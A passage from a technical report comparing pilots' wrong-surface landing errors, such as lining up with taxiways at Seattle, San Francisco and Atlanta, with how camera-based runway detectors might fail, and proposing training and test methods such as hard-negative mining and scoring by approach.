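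At San Francisco, the captain began his final turn at about 23:54:28. The crew asked about the lights 77 seconds later and added power 20 seconds after that. Albright, a former US Air Force pilot, thinks the real cause was a habit of flying visual approaches without looking at course guidance. Neither pilot noticed that the main displays showed no ILS frequency, which fits his explanation. But one flight is not enough to show a habit, and the unusual tuning procedure is enough to explain the missing frequency.

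Fatigue probably makes both problems worse. At San Francisco, the first officer had been awake for more than 12 hours and the captain for longer, and they reported feeling tired from about two hours before the incident. *Flight Crew Expectation Bias* recommends training pilots to question what they see, but warns that fatigue can make this less effective.

The cases do not show how much fatigue contributed, because no rested crew flew the same approach at San Francisco with the same expectations and the ILS untuned. The evaluation flights at Atlanta suggest that the view could mislead rested pilots too, so fatigue may have affected whether the crew corrected the mistake more than whether they made it.

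### Illusions about height

Pilots also experience visual illusions on approaches to the correct runway. The best known is the black-hole illusion, which occurs at night when a lit runway is surrounded by dark, featureless ground. Pilots feel that they are too high and descend below the safe path.

One explanation for low approaches is that pilots underestimate distance. *Perception of Perspective Angles* argues that people who judge distance only from converging edges may greatly underestimate it. An aircraft 300 metres up and 5.7 kilometres from the runway is on a 3-degree path. If the pilot thinks the runway is only 4.5 kilometres away, the path seems to be 3.8 degrees, so the pilot thinks the aircraft is too high and descends below the correct path.

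*Visual slant misperception and the 'black-hole' landing situation* proposes that by day the visual system can work out the runway's slant from perspective information in the ground on both sides. At night that information is missing, so the visual system has to use the edge lights instead.

In *Visual misperception in aviation*, Gibb, Schvaneveldt and Gray (2008) asked 20 pilots to hold a 3-degree path in a simulator while the researchers varied the approach lights and scattered objects on the terrain. On approaches to a long, narrow runway, the pilots flew the sagging, low path typical of black-hole accidents between 8.3 and 0.9 kilometres out. The scattered objects did not help. A common type of approach lighting also led to low approaches, and a combination of approach lights and side lights gave the worst results. Novices flew more stable approaches than experienced pilots, perhaps because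 the experienced pilots were actively searching for cues.

Approach lights made a sideways error easier to see at Atlanta, but in Gibb and colleagues' simulator they made pilots worse at judging their height.

Small changes in viewpoint can also affect how pilots fly an approach. Jacobs, Morice and colleagues (2018), in *Eye position affects flight altitude in visual approach to landing*, asked novices, trainees and certified pilots to hold a 3.71-degree path in a laptop simulator. Each person flew 40 approaches. In eight of them, the software slowly raised or lowered the viewpoint by a barely noticeable 4 centimetres. All three groups flew higher when the viewpoint was raised and lower when it was lowered. This suggests that pilots judge their path partly by where the runway appears relative to the cockpit.

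The evidence for the underlying perceptual errors is less direct. PsyPost's *Study on the black hole effect suggests basic perceptual errors* (2021) describes an experiment with line segments that resembled runway edge lights. The results supported parts of the researchers' explanation, but the segments did not fully match what a pilot sees at night, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the same errors affect pilots in a flight simulator.

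An unusual runway width also distorts the pilot's sense of height. A runway narrower than the pilot is used to looks further away, so the pilot feels too high and tends to fly too low. A wider one has the opposite effect.

These experiments are good evidence that pilots misjudge height, but they provide little evidence of why a crew picks the wrong strip, because each simulated approach had a known target. The remedies for the two errors also differ. Fear of Landing's *Descending into Illusion* points out that a quick look at the instruments may not reveal a black-hole approach, because attitude, speed and altitude all seem close to normal. A crew approaching a parallel taxiway, however, can catch the error by glancing at a correctly tuned localizer.

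The two kinds of error can combine. A crew that takes a narrow taxiway for a wide runway may also overestimate its height.

Illusions about height should affect a camera system less than a pilot. The system calculates its position from the runway's corners and true dimensions, so dark surroundings should not bias the result if the corners are correct. The camera is fixed to the aircraft, so its viewpoint does not shift the way a pilot's can. Choosing the wrong strip is a more serious problem, because the system then uses the wrong corners and possibly the wrong dimensions.

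### Finding out what a network relies on

A network can learn to recognize runways by features that only happen to accompany them in its training pictures, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. If most of the runways in those pictures are dark strips between green fields, the network may learn to look for that contrast and fail on a pale runway in a desert. This is hard to detect with ordinary tests because test pictures often contain the same coincidence. In another example of shortcut learning, networks trained on everyday photographs often rely more on surface texture than people do.

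Ganeriwala and colleagues' small classifier may be an example. They expected it to separate taxiways from runways by line colour, but it had not learned this simple rule and confused the two when their pavement textures were similar.

To find which parts of a picture most affect the output of Daedalean's network, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares in pictures from approaches at Brno and Buochs and in Florida, then measured how much the output changed. The pictures had already been cropped to the runway, so the results can show which parts of a runway matter for measuring its position, but not why the system would choose a runway over a taxiway.

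Valentin and colleagues looked inside their network instead. The method has four steps:

1. The network divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm finds 512 recurring patterns in those numbers, called atoms, and approximates each patch as a combination of eight of them.
3. The researchers measure how often each atom is active in pictures from four sources (Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps and X-Plane). They label the half with the most consistent rates "contentful" and the other half "stylistic".
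4. They estimate how much each atom contributes to the predicted runway corners.

Contentful atoms accounted for about 82% of the total contribution. In the examples shown, contentful atoms respond to threshold markings, pavement edges and the horizon, while stylistic atoms respond to features such as a simulator's textures.

This is fairly good evidence that the network does not depend mainly on the look of one image source, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a runway from a taxiway. Taxiway edges look alike in all four sources, so an atom that responds to any pavement edge would count as contentful. The researchers make a similar point about clear skies, which all four sources share.

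The 82% score also does not predict accuracy. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, scored 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The researchers did not remove individual atoms to see whether the predictions changed, so the method shows which atoms the network could be using but does not fully establish that those atoms cause its predictions.

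According to Bougacha and colleagues, the first LARD dataset includes a hand-picked set of real pictures taken in difficult conditions, and the developers of the YOLO-RWY detector reported separate results for ordinary and difficult real pictures. Separate results can show whether performance drops in difficult conditions, but a single score does not show whether the detector missed a runway or drew a box around a taxiway.

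Balduzzi and colleagues report that Daedalean's system performed well in its flight tests. But even if it never chose a wrong surface in the 18 approaches, its true error rate could be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

### The misleading features one by one

None of these studies measured how often a detector chooses the surface that misled a crew. The comparisons below therefore combine measurements of related behaviour with inference.

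#### Shape and width

Taxiway T at Seattle looked like a runway partly because of its square end and wide shoulders. Valentin and colleagues' examples show that pavement edges activate contentful atoms in their network, so it is reasonable to infer that the edges of a runway-shaped taxiway would activate some of the same atoms.

A detector cannot distinguish a runway from a taxiway by width in pixels, because it has to accept a wide range of widths for the same runway. In Bougacha and colleagues' sample camera, a runway less than 7 pixels wide at 6 kilometres is about 140 pixels wide at 280 metres. Proportions are more useful, but at Seattle the taxiway and the neighbouring runway had similar proportions. From 3 kilometres away, the taxiway with its shoulders would be about 16 pixels wide and the runway about 18, and both would be about 23 pixels high.

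#### Brightness

At Seattle, crews noticed the pale concrete first, and at Atlanta, the captain turned toward a bright set of lights. A detector may also favour the strip with the stronger contrast, but no measurement in this report confirms that.

Developers often vary the brightness of training pictures at random, as Ganeriwala and colleagues did. This teaches a network to cope with dark and bright pictures, but not to ignore a bright taxiway beside a dull runway, because changing the brightness of the whole picture leaves the taxiway brighter than the runway.

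A camera image may also differ in brightness from what the pilot sees. Daedalean's camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so in poor light its images looked darker than the scene did to people on board. This difference has been measured, but its effect on wrong-surface errors is unknown. A dull runway might disappear from the image while a bright taxiway stayed visible, or both might disappear.

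#### Glare

Glare is the most likely cause of failures shared by pilots and detectors, because it affects the light before it reaches either the eye or the camera. If glare hides the paint's colours from a pilot, an ordinary colour camera probably captures little contrast either. Ganeriwala and colleagues' final classifier would be especially vulnerable, since they cropped its pictures to make it depend on line colour.

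This is still an inference. A polarising filter or an infrared camera might recover some of the contrast, and a camera mounted away from the cockpit would capture slightly different reflections.

#### Missing lights and markings

Crews are poor at reacting when a feature they expect to see is missing. The crews at Nice, Delhi and Lexington all continued, at least for a time, toward runways without the usual lights. A detector might do better because, unlike a crew, it does not make up a reason for the missing feature.

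Every labelled runway in LARD 2.0 has threshold stripes, so a detector trained on it could learn that a strip without stripes is less likely to be a runway. Some of Valentin and colleagues' contentful atoms respond to threshold markings. But the sample camera shows the stripes only within about 1.7 kilometres, so beyond that distance the detector has to recognise runways whose stripes aren't visible. The dataset leaves out approach lights at night, and nothing comparable is known about them.

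#### Order among parallels

At San Francisco, the captain chose one strip to the right of the correct runway because another runway was dark. An ordinary detector returns a box for everything that looks like a runway. It does not count strips, so it cannot make that mistake by itself.

Valentin and colleagues' network does have to use the runways' left-to-right order, because a coloured square indicates whether it should find the left, right or centre runway. Its low median error suggests it usually finds the correct runway, but its average error of 4.4 pixels means some errors were very large. The researchers attribute these to pictures in which the runway was partly hidden or out of frame.

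Some of the network's error could also come from choosing the wrong runway. From 3 kilometres away, San Francisco's parallel runways are about 68 pixels apart in a full-size image. If 2% of predictions were wrong by that much, they would add about 1.4 pixels to the average error. The paper does not report how often the network chose the wrong parallel runway, and it does not test the network with one runway closed.

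#### Similar alignment

A parallel taxiway appears from the same angle as the runway, and the road at Jaipur did too. The runways at Jabara and Ellsworth were nearly in line with the intended ones.

Because of the approach cone in LARD 2.0, most of its labelled runways point roughly toward the camera. A detector trained on them may learn to ignore strips that cross the view, though this too is an inference. It would then reject many roads but not a parallel taxiway. No experiment is needed for a runway at the wrong airport, because a detector that boxes Jabara's runway has correctly found a runway.

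### Do human errors predict machine errors?

Places where many crews made the same mistake suggest that a detector could make it too. At Seattle, pilots from at least five operators lined up with one taxiway. At Las Vegas, about one aircraft a day lined up with a taxiway until the airport painted it. These crews presumably differed in experience, fatigue and expectations, but at each airport they saw the same pavement. Some of the ambiguity must therefore be in the scene itself, which a camera would also capture.

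People also choose a detector's training pictures and decide what counts as a runway. If they leave out confusing scenes, the detector is not trained to handle them.

The argument that a detector would not repeat the crews' mistakes starts with the crews that landed correctly. Six did so at Newark, and 24 flew the Dublin approach without reported trouble. They saw nearly the same scene as the crews that erred, so something about the crew must have made the difference. Expectation, fatigue and distraction are the obvious candidates. A network that processes one image at a time has none of these and would assess a taxiway's green lights afresh in every frame.

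Networks also fail in ways that would not trouble a pilot. The aircraft's own shadow disrupted TaxiNet, and the detector trained only on X-Plane pictures did poorly on runways from other image sources. Valentin and colleagues' network has a more basic limitation. For each runway corner, it gives every patch *p* a weight *α*ₚ and calculates the corner's position as

*c* = Σ *α*ₚ*c*ₚ,

where *c*ₚ is the centre of the patch. The weights are positive and always add up to 1, so the formula returns a position for every picture. Shown nothing but open sea, the network would still report four runway corners.

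The researchers therefore added a monitor that checks whether enough of the usual atoms are active. Using 34 of the 512 atoms, it would rank a random picture containing a runway above a random picture with all four runway corners out of frame about 96% of the time. They did not test it specifically on taxiways, whose pavement edges may activate some of the same atoms.

That formula also weakens the claim that a detector has no expectations. The network's designers assumed that an earlier stage would always supply a picture with a runway in it, and the network has no way to signal that a picture lacks one. A crew makes a similar assumption when it tries to pick out the runway without checking that the strip ahead is one. Unlike a tired crew's expectation, the network's assumption is the same on every flight, so engineers can find it and test for it.

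Human errors are a useful guide to where a detector may fail, but not to how often. They are most useful for glare and runway-shaped taxiways, which misled several crews for partly physical reasons. They are less useful when the mistake depended on a crew's memory or workload. At Lexington, for example, the first officer had seen lights out the night before and so had an explanation for the unlit runway. Human errors don't help predict failures like the one involving a shadow in TaxiNet, which have to be found by testing the network itself.

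### When both checks fail together

The question matters most if a camera system is supposed to catch a pilot's mistakes, or a pilot the system's, because a second check is most valuable when it fails at different times from the first.

Suppose that a pilot and a camera system each choose the wrong surface once in 1,000 landings. These numbers are invented and much higher than the real rate for pilots. The chance that both fail on the same landing is

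*P*(both fail) = *P*(pilot fails) × *P*(camera fails, given that the pilot fails).

The result depends almost entirely on the last term:

| How often the camera fails in scenes that fool the pilot | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, the same as elsewhere (independent failures) | Once in 1,000,000 landings |
| 1% | Once in 100,000 |
| 10% | Once in 10,000 |
| 50% | Once in 2,000 |

Adding the camera makes uncaught errors 1,000 times rarer if its failures are independent of the pilot's, but only twice as rare if it fails in half the scenes that fool the pilot. The camera's overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000 in every row, so an ordinary accuracy test would give the same result for all of them.

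*Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* (Zouzou, 2025), a thesis based on work at Airbus, also states that redundant systems should fail independently and that at least three are needed for a majority to outvote a faulty one. But voting makes shared failures worse. If glare leads both the pilot and the camera to choose the taxiway, they will outvote a correct GPS check.

A check that does not use the view outside avoids this problem. After San Francisco, the NTSB asked for position information that was independent of the existing ILS backup and worked differently from it. GPS could often provide this. Zouzou puts the GPS error near the runway at about 30 metres, small enough to separate runway 27R at Atlanta from taxiway M, about 95 metres away.

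Zouzou presents vision-based landing partly as a way to land if the pilots are incapacitated. In that case the pilots and the camera cannot both mistake the runway, so the important question is whether the camera fails at the same time as GPS or the ILS.

Where the camera does back up a pilot, engineers need to measure how often it fails in scenes that fool pilots. To show that this rate is below 1% (at 95% confidence), they would need about 300 such scenes without a failure. In the hypothetical example, collecting 300 from ordinary flights would take about 300,000 landings. They would need far fewer landings if they started with places where crews have already made the mistake.

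## Building training and test sets from known confusions

Developers can use existing tools to turn the incident record into test images. Bougacha and colleagues' software accepts any list of camera positions, including flight paths recorded from aircraft broadcasts. Most of the work is choosing the places, positions and conditions, and labelling things that are not runways.

### Choosing the airports

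| Kind of confuser | Examples from the record |
|---|---|
| Parallel taxiway that looks like a runway | Seattle-Tacoma, Palm Springs, Las Vegas, Palm Beach |
| Close or offset parallel runways | San Francisco, Nice, Delhi |
| Another airport almost in line | Jabara for McConnell, Ellsworth for Rapid City |
| Road near the approach | Jaipur, Adelaide |

Most wrong-surface events involve general aviation, but LARD 2.0 covers only busy airports, which almost certainly excludes small ones like Jabara. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) rules out confusion between neighbouring runways by assuming that the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway. With LARD 2.0's cone, that assumption would exclude the first 1.6 kilometres of an approach to either of San Francisco's parallel runways.

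The record covers only what misled people, so developers should also run the detector over many other airports and collect its own mistakes. They also need some airports with ordinary taxiways, to find out whether the known trouble spots are harder for the detector.

Each airport should then go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* divides its images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar. For confusers, a split by runway is not strict enough, because it could put the same taxiway in both sets. Taxiway T at Seattle, for example, is visible on approaches to the runways on both sides of it.

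### Lining up the camera with the taxiway

LARD 2.0 places the camera no more than 3 degrees to either side of a runway's extended centreline, measured from the threshold. Suppose a parallel taxiway is a distance *s* from the runway and their ends are level. A camera on the taxiway's own extended centreline is within the 3-degree limit only if its distance from the threshold is at least

*d* = *s* / tan 3°.

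For a taxiway 400 feet (122 metres) from the runway, as at Philadelphia, *d* is about 2.3 kilometres, which an airliner flies in about half a minute. Closer than that, none of the views sampled for the runway are from an aircraft lined up with the taxiway.

| Confuser | Distance from runway centreline | Closest view from in line with the confuser |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiway M, Atlanta | 95 m | 1.8 km |
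| Taxiway E, Philadelphia | 122 m | 2.3 km |
| Taxiway T, Seattle | 183 m | 3.5 km |
| Road, Jaipur | 380 m | None within 6 km |

Such views are also rare further out. On average, only about one of the 30 random positions per runway would be within 10 metres of the extended centreline of a taxiway like Philadelphia's.

A network could learn a bad shortcut from this gap. One kilometre out on a normal descent, the runway ahead points straight up the image, while a taxiway 122 metres to the side slants about 60 degrees from vertical. If close-up taxiways nearly always slant in training, the network may learn that any strip pointing straight up is a runway. It would then score well on the benchmark but fail on an approach like the one at Philadelphia. The sample camera can show threshold stripes only within about 1.7 kilometres, so the missing views also include every view in which the network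 could recognise the taxiway by its lack of stripes.

The remedy is to sample the same range of positions around the taxiway's centreline as for a runway. Some of the simulated flights should line up late, as Continental 1883 did at Newark.

### Sun, water and lights

To find out which feature misleads a detector, developers should keep the camera position fixed and change one thing at a time. At San Francisco, they could render each view four times, with runway 28L lit or dark and with or without airliners on taxiway C. If the detector labels the taxiway a runway only when 28L is dark, the closure caused the error. Investigators could not test the Air Canada crew this way. At Seattle, developers would vary the sun's position and the wetness of the pavement, and at Atlanta, the brightness of each set of lights.

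Bougacha and colleagues' scenario files already specify the date and time, and both of their flight simulators let users control the weather and lighting.

Simulated glare may still be easier to handle than real glare. The glare at Seattle made the paint colours unreadable, but a simulator that only darkens wet pavement would leave them readable, so a detector that passes in the simulator could still fail at the airport.

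Airfield lights are also difficult to simulate. At the lowest setting, a runway light shines at about 1/625 of its full brightness, but an ordinary digital picture has only 256 brightness levels per colour. The software therefore has to calculate the light's brightness before imitating the camera's exposure. It also has to model the direction in which each light shines. If a simulator made Seattle's one-directional flashing lights equally bright from every side, it would give the detector a clue that the crews did not have.

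The best check is to compare rendered pictures with real ones taken from the same positions. Investigators at Atlanta and Nice re-enacted approaches at night, and a calibrated camera on such a flight could take the real pictures. At Seattle the flights would have to take place in winter, soon after rain. If the detector gives the taxiway similar confidence scores in the real and rendered pictures, developers have some reason to trust a larger set of rendered pictures.

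### Labelling the confuser

LARD 2.0 has a single class, "runway". A label for a confuser should give its kind, its outline and the runway it resembles. Outlining a taxiway takes more manual work than outlining a runway. Bougacha and colleagues corrected their runway coordinates by training a network to find threshold stripes in overhead pictures, which wouldn't work for taxiways because they have no such stripes.

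A wrong parallel runway, or a runway at the wrong airport, must keep the label "runway", and the clearance belongs in a separate field. If developers labelled 28L as "not a runway" whenever the clearance was for 28R, the network would receive contradictory labels for identical pictures. A closed runway must also keep the label "runway", with the closure recorded separately, if nothing in the picture shows that it is closed.

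### Training with hard negatives

A hard negative is a training or test image containing a confuser that is labelled as not being a runway. A detector normally treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, which already includes the taxiways in existing training images. But most background is easy. In the satellite images that Cai and colleagues used for *Airport Detection Using End-to-End Convolutional Neural Network with Hard Example Mining*, only about 5% of more than 400,000 background examples were hard. The hard ones included highways, riverbanks and coastlines.

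Hard-negative mining concentrates the training on such examples:

1. Developers train a detector in the ordinary way.
2. They run it on training pictures and collect the background regions that it most confidently calls runways.
3. They train it again with more weight on those regions, and repeat the process.

Cai and colleagues measured the effect on finding whole airports:

| Training method | Share of boxes that were false | Share of airports missed |
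|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Hard negatives | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Hard negatives and hard airports | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| The same, with airports and background reweighted | 3.3% | 5.4% |

Mining only hard negatives removed most of the false boxes but made the network miss many more airports. Adding airports that were difficult for the network recovered much of the loss, and reweighting recovered the rest but added some false boxes.

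A landing system could have the same problem. If its hard negatives include many pale strips without threshold stripes, it may reject a real runway that looks like that. Missing the runway is usually safer than choosing a taxiway, because the crew can go around, but a system that often loses the runway is of little use. Developers should therefore collect images of unusual runways as carefully as images of confusers. Unusual runways include narrow runways, newly paved runways without tyre marks, and visual runways marked only with a number and a centreline.

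In *A Deep Learning Approach For Airport Runway Detection and Localization*, Khelifi, Gemici and colleagues worked on a closer task, finding individual runways in satellite images. They added 1,000 highway pictures to a dataset of 4,000 runway pictures. On 200 runway pictures and 100 highway pictures, the better of their two networks found 88% of the runways with a precision of 99%, so about one box in 100 was false. They did not report results for a network trained without the highway pictures, so the result does not show how much those pictures helped.

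No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of hard negatives on a forward-looking runway detector. Studies of quite different tasks suggest some limits:

- Rendered confusers may help less with real ones. *PERSIST* (2026) describes detectors that find cuts between shots in a video. Training on rendered hard negatives reduced false detections by 32% on a benchmark, from 887 to 603, but by only 8% on natural footage, from 2,665 to 2,447. Captions and other text on the screen still caused many errors, although the training set had 4,024 examples of them.
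- One source is not enough. *Breakout-picker* (2026), on damage in borehole walls, reports that hard negatives mainly reduced false positives. But the negatives came from a single dataset and did not cover everything that could confuse the network.
- More is not always better. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) warns that adding too many background pictures dilutes the examples of the object itself.

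The first result is the most worrying for runway detection, where developers would probably render most of the confusers.

Another option is to give taxiways their own class. The detector would draw a box labelled "taxiway" instead of ignoring the strip, and a later stage could use that box to decide which strip is which. This might have prevented the counting error at San Francisco. A separate class also makes mistakes easier to count. But a runway wrongly classed as a taxiway would disappear from the list of places to land.

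Some pictures do not contain enough information to separate the two classes. At 6 kilometres, Taxiway T at Seattle looks only about one pixel narrower than the runway beside it. Training cannot fix this, so the system must be able to answer "unsure" at long range and have a deadline for giving a firm answer.

### Scoring whole approaches

An average score can hide a complete failure on one type of object. In the test set of *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which covers obstacles for pedestrians, people and cars make up 36% of the objects, so a detector could miss every fire hydrant and still have a high overall score.

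The invented numbers below show how the same thing could happen with runways. An error here means the system chose the wrong surface at any point when an aircraft would have followed its choice.

| Type of approach | Approaches | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known confuser | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Parallel taxiway, dry | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Parallel taxiway, wet with low sun | 100 | 20 | 20% |
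| All | 10,000 | 38 | 0.38% |

The system's overall rate looks good, but it fails on one approach in five in the conditions that misled crews at Seattle. A report should give false positives per approach for each type of confuser and the share of approaches on which the detector lost the real runway.

Counting by approach also separates brief errors from lasting ones. A camera taking 10 pictures a second records about 800 between 6,000 and 280 metres. If a detector boxes a taxiway in 0.1% of all pictures and the errors are scattered at random, 55% of approaches have at least one, but each lasts a tenth of a second and tracking would remove most of them. If the errors instead fill whole approaches, one approach in 1,000 has a false box from beginning to end. The second case is much more dangerous, but the score per picture is the same in both.

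Developers also have to fix the confidence cut-off before the final test. In *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, a study of small-drone detection in thermal video, Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) set their cut-off so that about 5% of drone-free calibration images would trigger a detection. They warn that this does not guarantee the same rate in new scenes. They also found that the models that located drones most often were not always the best when false alarms had to be kept low. Similarly, the runway detector with the highest mAP may not be the best at avoiding taxiways.

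### How many approaches a test needs

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches without an error, or about 47,000 if one error occurs.

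Thirty thousand pictures are not a substitute. At 800 pictures per approach, they amount to fewer than 38 approaches. If a detector that boxes the taxiway in one picture always does so for the whole approach, the test only shows that the rate is below about 8%. More generally, for *m* pictures per approach with a correlation *r* between their errors, the effective number of independent pictures is

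*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 pictures are worth about 370.

Simulation makes it practical to test a detector on large numbers of approaches. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 30,000 images from one source, which took 15 to 40 hours to generate on standard hardware. At one image per second, 30,000 approaches of 80 seconds each would need 2.4 million images, or about 1,200 to 3,200 hours at the same rate. Twenty computers could finish in a week, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

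Approaches to the same taxiway are not fully independent either, because they share its shape and surroundings. A detector that passed at all 41 airports with FAA arrival alerts could still fail at up to 7% of similar airports. One option is to approve the system only for listed airports and test it at each one. Supporting a claim about airports in general requires testing at many more airports, and adding pictures of the same ones would not help much.

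Concentrating on known confusers saves approaches only if developers know how common each type of scene is, because the overall error rate is

*P*(error) = Σ *P*(scene type) × *P*(error in that type).

If one approach in 200 has a wet, runway-like taxiway under a low sun, 300 error-free tests of that scene would show with 95% confidence that it causes at most about one error per 20,000 approaches. Showing the same limit with ordinary approaches would take about 60,000 error-free tests. However, nobody seems to have published how often these scenes occur, and the total error rate also has to include approaches with no known confuser.

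### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out detailed objectives for such data in a concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law. Issue 02 dates from March 2024. According to EASA (2026), a proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026, and a separate proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation appeared in November 2025.

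Several objectives in Issue 02 bear directly on confusers:

- The test set must share no data points with the training or validation sets. Ideally it consists of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate.
- Developers should test edge and corner cases within the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera system.
- They should also test inputs unlike the training data, and inputs chosen to make the network fail.
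- They should give a limit on how much worse the system may perform in service than in development. EASA notes that theoretical limits for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful, and that limits based on testing require a large test set.

Requiring that the training and test sets share no data points is a weak condition, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart could still be placed in different sets. Splitting the data by airport is much stricter.

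An aircraft lined up with a taxiway 122 metres from the runway leaves LARD 2.0's normal approach cone at 2.3 kilometres. It may be lined up there because the system mistook the taxiway for the runway, so the detector's behaviour after that point should still count. Without the requirement to test unfamiliar inputs, a developer could argue that this behaviour doesn't count because the aircraft is outside the ODD.

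EASA also warns that changing a model after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new one. In hard-negative mining, for example, developers who find a taxiway error in the test set and train on it can no longer use that taxiway to test whether the detector handles new ones. Since a limited number of airports have a record of confusion, developers should reserve some for future test sets.

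*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's demand for evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps. One suggested method divides the range of conditions into small cells and checks the data in each. Ten conditions with five levels each make almost 10 million cells, so LARD 2.0's 110,000 images would fill only about 1% of them, even if every image fell in a different cell.

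A dataset can cover every combination of distance, angle, weather and time of day and still include no runway-like taxiways, if all its pictures come from airports without them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the operational design domain (ODD) guides which data developers collect. Developers should therefore list the type of confuser and its distance from the runway among the ODD's conditions, so that missing taxiway pictures show up as a gap in coverage.
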